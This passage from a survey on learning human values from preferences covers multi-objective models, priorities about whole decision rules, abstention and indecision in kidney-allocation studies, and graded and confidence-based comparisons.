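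Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, extended the method to sequences of actions. They simulated 15 firefighters who weighed professionalism against saving lives whatever the consequences, and 28 car users who cared about safety, comfort and reaching their destination. Each simulated person compared sequences on every value separately and then overall. On new comparisons, the learned scores matched the firefighters' judgments about professionalism 97% of the time, up from 86% with an earlier method that focused less on the meaning of each value. For the car users, agreement rose from 75% to 88% on safety and from 65% to 75% on comfort. Agreement on overall preferences rose less, from 92% to 97% for the firefighters and from 89% to 91% for the car users.

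The method assumes that people nearly agree on what each value means. The simulated users all meant the same thing, but patients might disagree about whether a vague answer is kind. They might also call an answer kinder because they like it better overall, and then we would learn little more from the separate questions than from the overall one. If patients care about brevity but nobody thinks to ask about it, the program has to attribute its influence to honesty or kindness.

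### If people have only a few values

Learning people's values from their choices would be easier if they had few values. *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, an online essay, argues that they do. It proposes that evolution compressed human motivation into a small number of channels, so that small genetic changes could alter behaviour. It uses a formula by Abbeel and Ng to estimate how many demonstrations a program would need to learn a person's values. If values had 1,000 dimensions and people looked about 100 steps ahead, the program would need more than 20 billion demonstrations. With ten dimensions, it would need about 200 times fewer.

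That is still more than 100 million demonstrations, but Abbeel and Ng's formula gives a number that is certain to be enough, and a program might manage with far fewer. The formula also assumes the features are known and guarantees only that the program will perform about as well as the person. It therefore does not measure how hard it is to discover which features people care about.

The essay suggests testing whether predictions of people's choices improve quickly at first and level off after roughly 150 comparisons, as they should if people have about ten values. This could show how many dimensions affect the choices in the test, but it wouldn't solve the consideration and bluntness problem. Changing the axes for k values means choosing k² numbers. Of these, k only set the units, and the other k² − k mix the values, which is two numbers for two values and 90 for ten. Asking people about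 each value takes less work if there are only a few, but it is still necessary.

One commenter objects that a value may be complex even if it takes up a single dimension. A language model may represent elephants with a single direction in its internal activity, but nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending one number. The direction works only because the model has already learned what elephants are. Similarly, a program might detect that people differ along one dimension that we would call fairness and still be unable to identify what they consider fair.

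Surveys provide some evidence that a few dimensions capture much of the difference in values between cultures. *EVALUESTEER* (2025) cites research in which two scales, traditional to secular and survival to self-expression, explained 70–75% of the variation across cultures. But we can't infer from this how many values one person has. If everyone cared equally about their children, that care would explain none of the variation between people, however much it influenced what each of them did.

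Working out how many values lie behind a person's choices can also be computationally hard. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* considers people who prefer one option only if it is at least as good on every value, and otherwise call the two incomparable. Finding the smallest number of values that explains such answers is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly for every large dataset. Researchers therefore usually choose the number in advance.

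### Priorities about a whole rule

So far we have assumed that each answer or route has its own points for each value, but some values don't work like this. A person who wants a food bank to treat two families equally can't say how fair it is to give today's parcel to the first family without knowing who gets the other parcels.

Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, model people who hold several *priorities* about how an automated decision rule should behave. A rule F specifies a decision for every case. Each priority j gives the whole rule a score u_j(F) and has a weight ω_j, and the weights add up to 1. The rule's total is

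U(F) = ω₁u₁(F) + ω₂u₂(F) + …

Developers usually ask about one case at a time, such as whether option y or option y′ is better in case x. To answer, the person has to work out what each priority implies for that case alone. For a given rule F, the gain from choosing y is

u_j(F with y in case x) − u_j(F with y′ in case x).

This gain may depend on what F does in the other cases. In Flanigan and Si's model, the person combines each priority's gains under every possible rule into one number, for example by averaging. The person then weighs the priorities against each other and answers with some noise.

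A priority is *perfectly separable* if the gain from a choice in one case is the same whatever happens in the other cases. Saving as many lives as possible is perfectly separable in simple emergencies, because the best choice in one emergency doesn't depend on the others. Flanigan and Si prove that Bradley–Terry and similar models correspond exactly to people whose priorities are all perfectly separable and who are never undecided. Anyone who fits such a model to answers about single cases therefore assumes that people have no priorities about the rule as a whole.

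Their main example has two recipients and two goods. Suppose a woman is helping to design a rule for giving out two food parcels, each of which can go to her brother or to a stranger. She has two priorities, equality and family. A rule's equality score is 1 if each person gets a parcel and 0 if one person gets both. Its family score is the share of parcels that go to her brother. She puts 90% of her weight on equality and 10% on family.

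| Rule | Equality | Family | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both to her brother | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| One each | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Both to the stranger | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Now we ask her who should get the first parcel. Giving it to her brother gains 1 point for equality if the second parcel goes to the stranger, and loses 1 point if the second also goes to her brother. She doesn't know which will happen, so she averages the two and gets zero. Giving it to her brother also gains half a point for family in either case. Her weighted total is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 in favour of her brother. The same calculation applies to the second parcel.

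Her answers don't reveal her egalitarianism. If she answers noisily enough that a lead of 0.05 makes her pick her brother 73% of the time, then someone who cares only about family but answers ten times less consistently also picks him 73% of the time. A program that fits a Bradley–Terry model to her answers will find that family explains them all perfectly. It will then recommend giving both parcels to her brother, which gives her a total of 0.10 when she could have had 0.95. As her weight on equality approaches 100%, this recommendation becomes as bad as the worst rule available.

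Flanigan and Si prove this for any *perfectly inseparable* priority, one for which, in every comparison, half of the possible rules give a gain of some fixed size and the other half give an equal loss. Removing such a priority changes only how noisy a person's answers seem. No method could tell from comparisons of single cases whether its weight is zero or 99%, even if the method allowed for such a priority. Besides equality, proportional shares and equal treatment of people who differ only in which group they belong to can also be perfectly inseparable.

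Other priorities about whole rules do affect people's answers, but a program can misinterpret them. Suppose the woman's only priority is that her brother should get 60% of the parcels and the stranger 40%. Flanigan and Si score such a priority as minus the sum of the squared differences from the target shares. One parcel each scores −0.02, both to her brother −0.32, and both to the stranger −0.72. If the other parcel goes to the stranger, choosing her brother scores 0.70 higher than choosing the stranger. If it goes to her brother, choosing him again scores 0.30 lower. Averaged over the two cases, choosing him scores 0.20 higher, so she favours him for each parcel. A program that treats the parcels separately would therefore give him both, although she would score one each much higher.

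### What the theorem assumes

The result depends on how people imagine the cases that the question leaves out. The model counts every possible rule equally, including rules that the person would never consider. This equal weighting matters more than the number of parcels. With ten parcels, we could score equality by how many the worse-off person gets. Giving one parcel to the brother instead of the stranger then raises the score if he gets fewer of the other nine and lowers it by the same amount if he gets more. Every way of giving out the other nine has a mirror image in which the brother and the stranger swap places, so the gains and losses still cancel.

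A real person might not weigh all the possibilities equally. Suppose the woman thinks there is a 60% chance that the other parcel will go to her brother. Choosing her brother for this one loses an average of 0.2 points for equality, and her weighted total becomes −0.18 + 0.05 = −0.13, so she favours the stranger. Equality now affects her answers, but a Bradley–Terry model would do even worse than before. It would score the stranger higher for each parcel, and following it would mean giving him both, which is the worst of the possible rules.

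We could avoid the problem by putting the missing information into the question. She will favour the stranger if we tell her that the other parcel is going to her brother, and her brother if we tell her that it is going to the stranger. This change in her answers reveals that she cares about equality. We could also ask her to compare whole rules, which is easy with two parcels but much harder with thousands of cases. The theorem doesn't apply to either kind of question. Flanigan and Si propose asking people to state their priorities in words.

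The theorem also assumes that we don't know how noisy her answers are. If we knew that she chose carefully, 73% would be surprisingly low for someone who cared only about family, because such a person would pick the brother almost every time. We could infer that she gave family little weight and gave the rest of the weight to something else. But we couldn't tell what that was, because any other perfectly inseparable priority would produce the same 73%.

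Finally, the theorem assumes that people always have an answer. Flanigan and Si consider torn or indifferent people separately, in simulations where every priority is separable.

It is less clear how well the model describes real people. Flanigan and Si cite research in which moral judgements fall into several distinct dimensions, such as harm, fairness and loyalty, and experiments in which people respond to both consequences and rules when they face moral dilemmas. They also cite evidence that people care about fair procedures as well as outcomes. But other research suggests that people often judge by quick intuition and find reasons afterwards, or that they treat some values as too sacred to trade. A weighted sum can approximate a sacred value by giving it nearly all the weight, but it can't represent a complete refusal to trade. Flanigan and Si use the totals as a convenient way to measure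 losses and do not claim that people always prefer the rule with the highest total.

### If one score predicts every choice

Someone who only wants to predict choices may have no reason to separate a person's values. If an overall score already predicts every choice a patient will make, splitting it into honesty and kindness can't improve the predictions, as long as the patient keeps making the same kind of choice and weighing the two values the same way. This holds even for new answers if the score covers them.

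But circumstances may change the weights. Suppose the patient with equal weights gets a serious diagnosis and tells us kindness should now count double. If we know each answer's points for honesty and kindness, we can calculate that A, which used to lead by a point, is now tied with B at 5. With only an overall score, we couldn't calculate this. Splitting the score into consideration and bluntness doesn't help either, because the patient's weights on these were 1 and 0, and doubling either one doesn't change the ranking. We need to know what the patient means by kindness. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* makes a similar case for keeping values separate, so that an AI system can act on them under varying conditions.

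A split also matters for explaining decisions. The same work notes that programs which only imitate behaviour often can't explain it in terms of ethical principles. If a patient asks why a chatbot was so frank, it could reasonably tell them that honesty mattered most to them, but a score of 4 against 3 wouldn't explain the choice. Still, an explanation can sound sensible and be wrong. A traveller sent on a slower train by the Swiss model might be told that comfort came first, even though the model had partly constructed its own definition of comfort.

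For compromise, knowing people's values mainly saves us from having to find a good answer by trial and error. Suppose a patient cares only about honesty and her husband only about kindness, and they want one answer that both can read. Of the four answers in the first table, she prefers A and he prefers D. If we knew why, we could write an answer with A's 3 points for honesty and D's 4 for kindness, which each of them would like as much as their favourite. But once somebody had written this answer, the couple's overall scores would be enough to identify it. Flanigan and Si add that if people could see which priorities were in conflict, they could agree to a compromise knowing what they were giving up.

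The objection fails for a different reason when the priorities are about whole rules. A score based only on family correctly predicts every answer the woman gives about a single parcel. But the food bank has to choose a rule for both parcels, and following the score would mean giving both to her brother.

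## Abstentions and reports of indecision

The people in our examples have always picked something when asked, however torn they were. Many real people would rather not choose, and a forced choice doesn't record that reluctance. Letting them abstain adds information and can sometimes show that a person holds more than one value, which overall scores alone never can. But people decline to choose for several reasons, and each reason implies something different about their values.

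### Reasons for not choosing

Suppose a patient compares a frank draft of a message about a test result with a gentle one and says that neither is better. She may be *indifferent*, meaning that nothing she values gives her much reason to prefer either. Or the drafts may be *incomparable* for her, because she has strong reasons to prefer the frank one for its honesty and the gentle one for its kindness, so neither is better but they aren't equal. She may lack information she needs, such as how serious the result is. Or she may have a preference but refuse to act on it, perhaps because she doesn't want to be responsible for a hard decision.

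We can often tell indifference from incomparability by slightly improving one option. Suppose we correct a typo in the frank draft. If the two drafts were equal before, the frank one must now be better, so if the patient still has no preference, the drafts were not equal. Similarly, someone torn between poverty in a democracy and comfort without political freedom would probably still be torn if offered a hundred dollars towards the move.

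The economists Kfir Eliaz and Efe Ok built a general test on this idea in *Indifference or Indecisiveness?* (2006). A person counts as indifferent between two options only if both compare in the same way with every third option. Here the person prefers the corrected frank draft to the original frank draft but not to the gentle one, so they are not indifferent between the original and the gentle draft. The test relies only on choices, but people must be allowed to choose both options, because a single forced pick doesn't show whether they preferred it.

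One weakness of the test is that the improvement may be too small to matter. A patient who judges everything by a single score but ignores differences below a certain size would also fail to prefer the corrected draft to the alternative. We can check whether she prefers the corrected draft to the original, and we can make the improvement larger. If the drafts are nearly equal, a modest improvement should be enough to create a preference, while someone who is badly torn may need a very large one.

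The philosopher Ruth Chang proposed a further possibility in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002). Two options are *on a par* if they are comparable even though neither is better and they are not equal. Mozart was clearly more creative than a terrible painter, so the two are comparable. A series of slightly better painters could connect the terrible one to Michelangelo. Chang argues that no small step could make a comparable pair incomparable, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable too. But neither seems more creative, and a slight improvement in one would not make him more creative than the other, so they aren't equal. Critics can reply that "comparable" is vague, and that small steps can add up. Choices don't help us decide who is right, because under both parity and incomparability, slightly improving one option need not make it better than the other.

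The table shows roughly what we would expect from each kind of person.

| Reason for not choosing | A small improvement to one option | More information | Forced to answer repeatedly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference | Settles it | Changes little | Splits about evenly |
| Incomparability or parity | Doesn't settle it | Changes little | May go either way |
| Ignorance | May not settle it | Often settles it | Guesses |
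| Refusal | Doesn't settle it | Changes little | Gives the same answer each time |

These are tendencies, and one person may have several reasons at once. Still, a single button marked "can't decide" clearly mixes very different cases.

### What an even split can hide

Forced choices mix these cases with ordinary noise and with disagreement between people. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* works out exactly how much they hide. It describes each person's response to a question by two numbers. One is a, the chance that the person has no pick. The other is m, the person's lean, which is the chance of picking A minus the chance of picking B. Three quantities then describe the population:

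- μ is the average lean.
- τ is the variance of the lean across people, which measures lasting disagreement.
- α is the average chance of having no pick.

Suppose that people with no pick flip a fair coin when forced to answer. The share choosing A is then (1 + μ)/2, so τ and α have no effect on it. A 50–50 vote could mean that everyone is choosing on a whim, that half the people always pick A and the other half always pick B, or that nobody has a preference. More generally, for a given μ, any combination of τ and α with α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ² produces the same votes.

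Asking the same person twice reveals the lasting disagreement. Record an answer as Y = 1 for A and Y = −1 for B. A person's average answer is m, because the coin flips cancel out. If the two answers are independent once we know who is answering, the average of their product for that person is m × m = m². Averaging over everyone gives

E[Y₁Y₂] = E[m²],

and subtracting the square of the overall average gives

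E[Y₁Y₂] − μ² = E[m²] − μ² = τ.

The left side is the covariance between the first and second answers. Noise within a person doesn't contribute to it, so it comes only from lasting differences between people.

Suppose 60% of answers favour A, and 72% of people give the same answer twice. Then μ = 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, the average product is 0.72 − 0.28 = 0.44, and τ = 0.44 − 0.04 = 0.40. τ is also always twice the gap between how often two different people disagree and how often one person gives two different answers. Here those rates are 48% and 28%, a gap of 20 percentage points.

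We still don't know whether the people who changed their answers had a passing preference or no preference. Four populations all split 60–40 when forced to choose.

| Population | Same answer twice, if forced | Abstain, if allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks A 60% of the time and B 40% | 52% | 0% |
| 32% always pick A, 12% always pick B, and 56% pick on a whim | 72% | 0% |
| 32% always pick A, 12% always pick B, and 56% have no preference | 72% | 56% |
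| Each time, everyone has a 32% chance of favouring A, 12% of favouring B and 56% of having no preference | 52% | 56% |

To tell all four populations apart, we need both to ask twice and to offer an abstain option. Asking twice separates the middle two from the other two, and an abstain option separates the first two from the last two. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* proves more generally that repeated forced choices identify μ and τ, one answer with an abstain option identifies μ and α, and the two together identify all three. Asking twice with an abstain option each time is also enough, and it shows whether the same people keep abstaining.

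Measuring abstention takes less data than measuring τ. By the paper's bounds, 185 answers are enough to estimate α to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence. Estimating τ to within 0.1 with the same confidence takes about 3,500 repeated pairs and 14,000 single answers. These bounds are very conservative, and a standard approximation suggests that a few hundred pairs would usually be enough.

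All the paper's tests use synthetic data generated under the theorems' assumptions. In one test, programs had to sort 360 simulated questions into those where a developer should average out noise, those where the chatbot should adapt to each user, and those where the developer should ask for more detail. Only the program given both repeated answers and abstentions could reliably recognise all three. This confirms the mathematics but doesn't test whether people meet the assumptions.

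When asked the same question again, people may remember their first answer and repeat it to seem consistent, which would make passing whims look like lasting disagreement. Even real lasting disagreement may come from different readings of the question rather than different values. An abstain button combines all the reasons for abstaining into one count. Separate buttons for "equally good" and "can't compare" would show how common each reason is, but only if people used them as intended.

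Treating an undecided person's choice as a fair coin flip is another strong assumption. Suppose 30% of people have no preference and choose whichever answer appears first, while the rest are evenly divided between A and B. If A always comes first, it gets 65% of the votes. Showing the answers in random order would fix this bias, but undecided people may have other habits whose effects randomisation can't remove.

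### Letting people flip a coin

In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) tested the fair-coin assumption on people. They asked online participants which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, giving each patient's age, drinking habits and number of dependent children. All participants saw the same 15 pairs. Sixty had to choose a patient, and 62 could instead say they would flip a coin.

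| | Votes for the more popular patient | Votes for the other patient | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced to choose | 751 | 149 | – |
| Allowed to flip a coin | 581 | 74 | 275 |

The forced group chose the more popular patient 83% of the time. If a coin flip means that the person would otherwise choose at random, counting it as half a vote for each patient should give about the same figure, but it gives 77%. Ignoring the coin flips gives 89%, which doesn't match either. McElfresh and colleagues reject both readings at the one percent level, though their test treats a participant's 15 answers as independent, which makes the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is.

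The totals suggest how the coin-flippers would have voted if they had been forced to choose. If the two groups were otherwise alike, and people who picked a patient would have picked the same one without the coin option, about 71% of the coin flips would have had to go to the more popular patient to match the forced group. On one question, 35 of the 62 participants who had the coin option used it, while 54 of the 60 who had to choose picked the same patient. Most of those 35 people probably favored that patient too but still preferred not to decide.

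McElfresh and colleagues describe a case in which two patients need a kidney and are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. When forced to choose, participants overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the lighter drinker, but most flipped a coin when they could. They evidently saw the difference, but may have thought that one drink a week shouldn't decide who lives. A system trained on the forced answers would learn to favour the lighter drinker every time, which most participants didn't do when they had an alternative.

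This case also complicates the small-improvement test. The patients are nearly identical, so competing values are unlikely to make them incomparable. Choosing to flip a coin looks more like a judgement about fairness. When forced to choose, people consistently favour one patient, as we would expect if they have a preference but refuse to act on it.

### Models of indecision

Statisticians have long had versions of the Bradley–Terry model that allow ties. Let d be A's lead over B. In a model that Rao and Kupper proposed in 1967, the chance of picking A is σ(d − c), the chance of picking B is σ(−d − c), and the rest are ties. The threshold c sets how large a lead the person needs. In Davidson's model from 1970, picking A, picking B and declaring a tie have chances in the ratio

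e^(d/2) : e^(−d/2) : ν,

where ν sets how common ties are.

These models differ on what happens if we throw the ties away. In Davidson's, the remaining picks follow the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula, so we lose data but the scores stay right. In Rao and Kupper's, the remaining picks exaggerate the lead. With d = 1 and c = 1, for example, A wins 50% of the time and B wins 12%, so A wins 81% of the comparisons that aren't ties, compared with 73% in the ordinary model for the same lead. In both models, people declare a tie because the scores are close, which is only one of the possible reasons.

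In a second study, McElfresh and colleagues compared five explanations for why people flip a coin. People might do so when the patients are about equally deserving, very unequally deserving, both deserving, or both undeserving, or when neither is better in every respect. The first explanation has the same mathematical form as Davidson's model. Each participant answered 40 questions about randomly generated patients, and the researchers fitted the models to half of the answers and tested them on the rest. They excluded the 26 people who never flipped a coin, which left 106.

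| Model | People for whom it predicted best |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 30 |
| Flips when the patients are about equal | 29 |
| Flips when both are deserving | 22 |
| Flips when they are very unequal | 11 |
| Flips when both are undeserving | 8 |
| Standard choice model | 5 |
| Random answers | 1 |
| Flips unless one is better in every respect | 0 |

The neural network was the best model for some people, but its typical performance was worse than random guessing because it had memorised the answers it was trained on. Among the explanations, closeness fitted the most people, but far from everyone. The typical differences were also small. The model based on closeness and the model based on both patients being deserving each gave the actual answer a probability of about 43%, compared with 33% for a random guess among three responses. With only 20 answers to learn from, we can't be confident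 about why any particular person flipped a coin.

The models based on closeness and on large differences also did better than the standard model at predicting the answers of people who had to choose. McElfresh and colleagues take this as evidence that these models describe people more accurately. But the better predictions may be partly due to the limit they set on the size of each person's weights. The two models count the gap between the patients twice, so within that limit they can represent people who choose more consistently than the standard model allows.

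### Doubts that people express, and language models don't

People also express doubt when they have no button for it. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should get a kidney. Each interviewee compared three pairs of patients and explained their reasoning. Six expressed uncertainty or a lack of confidence, and some of them said more information about the patients might change their decision. Four changed their opinions during the interview, which is a problem for any method that asks people twice and assumes their values stay the same in between.

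Flanigan and Si found far more indecision when they went back to the transcripts and looked for signs such as hedging, self-correction, going back and forth, and discomfort with choosing. Eighteen of the 20 people showed at least one sign, and eight did so on at least two of the three questions. One person seemed torn between strong reasons when comparing two patients, one who would live ten more years and had a dependent and another who would live twenty more years and had none. This person said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

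The gap between six people and 18 probably comes from the definitions, since many people hedge when they think aloud. The questions were also unusually hard. The first question pitted two features that the interviewee considered relevant against each other, and the researchers chose the other two questions because people in an earlier study had often changed their answers to them. We should therefore expect less indecision about ordinary chatbot answers.

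Language models are a poor substitute for people in studying indecision. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested several models from 2024 and 2025 on questions about which patient should get a kidney, with a coin flip as an option. The models almost never chose the coin flip. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it most, but still much less than people did. The models also rarely declined to choose when the coin flip was replaced with statements such as "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information". Newer models may behave differently, but a developer who used models like these to generate preference data would lose most of the information in abstentions.

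Dickerson and colleagues then trained four smaller models on 3,960 answers from McElfresh and colleagues' second study. The models began to flip coins, but more than 60% of their flips were on questions where the person had chosen a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped a coin. Some of these errors were unavoidable because the questions described the patients but not the person answering, so the models couldn't tell when two people would answer differently about similar patients.

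### What forcing an answer costs

The kidney studies suggest that forced answers misrepresent undecided people, but they don't measure how much this harms what we learn about their values. Flanigan and Si estimated this in simulations, using their model of people with several priorities. For each comparison between options A and B, the model separately adds up the weighted reasons for each option. It classifies the person as indifferent if the sum of the two totals is small, and as conflicted if both totals are large but nearly equal.

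Suppose a patient gives honesty and kindness a weight of one half each. In one comparison, A is 0.1 points more honest than B and equally kind. In another, A is 0.7 points more honest and B is 0.6 points kinder. A leads by 0.05 overall in both, so the Bradley–Terry model treats them alike. But in the first, the only reason to prefer either option is worth 0.05, while in the second, the reasons are worth 0.35 for A and 0.30 for B. With the thresholds that Flanigan and Si used, she is indifferent in the first case and in conflict in the second.

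One study simulated 40 people, each with five priorities, one for each feature of a candidate for some scarce good. A program asked each person questions until its estimates of these priorities settled, assuming that every answer followed the Bradley–Terry model. The simulated people did follow the model when they had a clear preference. When they were undecided, they flipped a coin, followed their most important priority, or chose the candidate most like themselves. The program then used its estimates to choose the best of five candidates.

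| What undecided people do | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Flip a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follow their most important priority | 1.1% | 17% |
| Choose whoever resembles them | 2.6% | 39% |

The average loss is measured as a share of the typical difference between the best and worst candidates, and the worst-case loss as a share of the largest possible difference. Most decisions were nearly as good as possible, but a few could go badly wrong. The estimated weights were much less accurate than the average losses suggest, with errors of 14–24% of the maximum possible. For example, when undecided people followed their top priority, the program gave that priority an extra 0.13 of the total weight on average. Forced choices may therefore be good enough for typical decisions but not for describing someone's values.

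Flanigan and Si then let the simulated people report that they were undecided. Suppose a person's only two priorities are honesty and kindness, and option A is ahead on honesty by exactly as much as option B is ahead on kindness. Ignoring noise, a forced pick of A shows only that honesty has more than half the weight. Now suppose people report conflict whenever the two weights differ by less than 40% of their total. Because the person could have reported conflict, a pick of A now shows that honesty has at least 70% of the weight. A report of conflict shows that honesty has between 30% and 70%.

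With both thresholds at 0.4, a program that used these reports reduced the total error in the weights to below 0.05 after about 25 questions and to 0.014 after 100. After 100 questions, the error was 0.16 for a program that received forced choices from people who followed the Bradley–Terry model even when undecided, and 0.34 for a program that discarded the undecided answers. The program that discarded answers did worst partly because the remaining answers no longer followed the model it assumed, much as in Rao and Kupper's model.

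Asking people whether they were indifferent or in conflict had almost no effect on the speed of learning. Having to learn the thresholds along with the weights also had almost no effect. One abstain button may therefore be enough if we already know a person's priorities and only want their weights. Abstentions stopped helping only when people were undecided about nearly everything.

These gains would probably be smaller in practice. The simulated people reported their indecision accurately apart from some noise, while real people might use the button to avoid thinking. The program was also given all five features in advance and chose the most informative questions it could. And it used the right explanation for each abstention, which may not be possible with real people, since some in the kidney data seem to flip a coin when both patients are deserving.

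### Choosing several options at once

We can also let people choose every option they wouldn't rule out, as Eliaz and Ok do in their test. Suppose a patient judges answers by several values and rules out an answer only if another is at least as good on every value and better on at least one. Each answer then has a list, or *vector*, of scores, one for each value, rather than a single score.

We earlier scored four answers for honesty and kindness: A (3 and 1), B (1 and 2), C (1 and 1) and D (2 and 4). Sets of choices can show whether the patient held those two values or their sum (consideration) and difference (bluntness), which we couldn't tell from overall scores.

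| Options | Keeps, if she values honesty and kindness | Keeps, if she values consideration and bluntness |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Both | A |
| B and D | D | Both |
| A and D | Both | Both |
| B and C | B | Both |

The choices in the middle column also suggest that she has more than one value. She keeps both A and B, and both A and D, but rules out B when D is available. If she kept both options only when their scores were equal, B and D would each have the same score as A, so she would keep both of them too.

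A single score could still explain these four choices if A's score lay between those of B and D and she ignored small differences. We can rule this out by adding an answer E, with 0 points for honesty and 2 for kindness. She prefers D to B and B to E, but when she compares A with any of the three, she keeps both answers. If she ignored differences up to some fixed size, D would have to outscore B by more than that size, and B would have to outscore E by more than that size. The scores of D and E would then be more than twice that size apart, so A's score could not be within that size of both. She must therefore have at least two values, or a threshold that changes from one comparison to another.

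For A, B, C and D, her choices are consistent with only one pair of rankings. One puts A first, then D, B and C, and the other puts D first, then B, A and C. Apart from ties, these are the rankings by honesty and by kindness. We can't learn from her choices what either value is called, how large the gaps are, or how much weight she gives each value. In other cases, her choices may not determine the rankings either. If there are three options and she keeps all of them in every comparison, two opposite rankings are enough to explain her choices, but any of the three could be in the middle.

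The method depends on her never trading one value against another. She would not rule out a far less honest answer if it were even slightly kinder. Few people seem to be that strict. McElfresh and colleagues' model of people who flip a coin unless one patient is better in every respect has an adjustable threshold but is still close to this rule. It was not the best model for any of the 106 participants.

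## Confidence ratings, graded answers and response times

An abstention can indicate a weak preference, but people usually pick an answer, and the pick doesn't show how strongly they prefer it. Developers can ask people how much better one answer is, how sure they are, or what they would pay for the better one. They can also measure how long people take to choose. These signals don't all measure the same thing.

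### Strength and confidence

*Preference strength* is how much better a person finds one option than another. *Confidence* is how sure the person is that their answer is right. The table shows four choices a patient might face. For the last column, we assume she would pick each option as often as her confidence suggests if we asked her many times.

| Choice | How much better the right option is for her | How sure she is | Lead inferred by a Bradley–Terry model |
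|---|---|---|---|
| The same message with or without a typo | 1 point | 99% | 4.6 |
| A message with the correct dose or a dangerous one | 100 points | 99% | 4.6 |
| Two operations, one far better for her than the other | 100 points | 55% | 0.2 |
| Two ways of wording the same sentence | 1 point | 55% | 0.2 |

The inferred leads depend entirely on her confidence. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) make the same point in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, using the examples of a spelling error and dangerous medical advice, either of which people would reject almost every time.

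An assistant needs to know both. If the patient chose an operation now, she would have a 45% chance of losing 100 points, so a perfectly reliable second opinion would be worth 45 points to her. An equally reliable opinion on the two wordings would be worth less than half a point.

The Bradley–Terry model goes wrong here because it assumes the same amount of noise in every choice. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, study a version in which the noise can vary:

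P(A over B) = σ((r(A) − r(B)) / q),

where q is the amount of noise. Choices reveal only the lead divided by q. A lead of 1 point with noise of 0.22 gives 99%, and so does a lead of 100 points with noise of 22. The standard model sets q to 1 everywhere, and only this assumption lets us read strength from how often people waver.

Suppose the patient picks the correct dose 100 times out of 100. This record has a 51% chance under a lead of 5 and a 99.5% chance under a lead of 10. Larger leads fit even better, so the estimate keeps growing until something other than the data, such as a penalty on large scores, stops it. If she is equally reliable about typos, that estimate grows in the same way. We learn which option she prefers each time, but not that she cares a hundred times more about the dose.

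Most datasets don't even contain these frequencies, because they ask about each pair only once.

This matters when a developer has to choose between chatbots. Suppose one chatbot gets the dose right but makes typos in two other answers, while another makes no typos but gets the dose wrong. The second wins two comparisons out of three, although the first is better by 98 points. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no method can always find the developer's preferred chatbot using only which answer the developer prefers to each question. Two developers could agree about every pair of answers but disagree about which questions matter most. Their data would be identical, so any method would have to recommend the same chatbot to both, even if they wanted different ones.

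### What "strongly better" adds

We could let the patient say whether an answer is strongly or only slightly better. Suppose she says "strongly" when the answer's lead, including noise, is more than c points. The chance that she picks A is still σ(lead/q), and the chance that she calls A strongly better is σ((lead − c)/q), where "lead" is A's lead without noise.

If one person has a lead of 1 point and noise of 1, and another has a lead of 10 points and noise of 10, both pick A 73% of the time. If both use a threshold of 1 point for "strongly", the first says "strongly" 50% of the time and the second 71%, so we can tell them apart. But if the second person's threshold is 10 points, both say it 50% of the time. Khorasani and colleagues note that thresholds that can vary freely absorb differences in noise. Graded answers therefore separate strength from noise only if we know something about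 the threshold for "strongly".

With a shared threshold, graded answers can also reveal how people differ. Ge and colleagues prove that one graded comparison per person is enough to identify the whole distribution of value vectors, which otherwise takes two plain comparisons per person. As before, they represent each person's weights on known features as an arrow of length one, θ. The question is also an arrow of length one, q. A person says "strongly" if

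θ · q ≥ τ,

where τ is a threshold between 0 and 1 that everyone shares. The left side is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows, so a threshold of 0.8 means that people say "strongly" when their arrow is within about 37 degrees of the question's.

Asking how strongly people prefer an answer can distinguish the population split over frankness from the one split over warmth, which single plain comparisons could not do. When two answers differ only in frankness, half the people in the first population say the franker one is strongly better, while nobody in the second population does.

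The proof recovers the distribution one moment at a time, starting with the mean. For the kth moment, we multiply the share of people who say "strongly" to each question by k copies of the question's arrow, then average over all questions. The result is the kth moment times a constant, plus terms that depend only on lower moments, which we already know. We can solve for the kth moment unless the constant is zero. For a plain comparison, which has a threshold of zero, the constant is zero for every even moment, so we cannot recover the spread. For almost every other threshold, the constant is not zero for any moment.

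One exception occurs with two features and a threshold of 0.5, where people say "strongly" if the question's direction is within 60 degrees of their arrow. Suppose a population has three equal groups whose arrows are 120 degrees apart. Apart from borderline cases, exactly one group says "strongly" to any question. The share of people who say "strongly" is therefore always a third, whichever way the three arrows point, so we can't tell from it what the groups value.

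The shared threshold is a strong assumption. Some people may never say "strongly", and their answers would be no more informative than plain comparisons. If such people split into two opposed groups, their answers would look the same whatever the groups disagreed about. Because every arrow still has length one, "strongly" shows only how closely a question matches a person's priorities. Developers must also be able to write pairs of answers that differ by a fixed amount in any direction, whereas for plain comparisons only the direction matters.

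### How response times help when the noise is unknown

Economists have studied a harder version of the problem, in which the noise can take any form. In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) explain that choice frequencies then reveal nothing about which option a person prefers on average. In their example, someone chooses between a guaranteed payment of 1 and a 5% chance of winning 20. The person's attitude to risk varies from moment to moment, and they take the guaranteed payment 60% of the time. Yet the gamble's average utility is higher by about 0.05, because the person's preference tends to be stronger when they favour the gamble than when they favour the payment.

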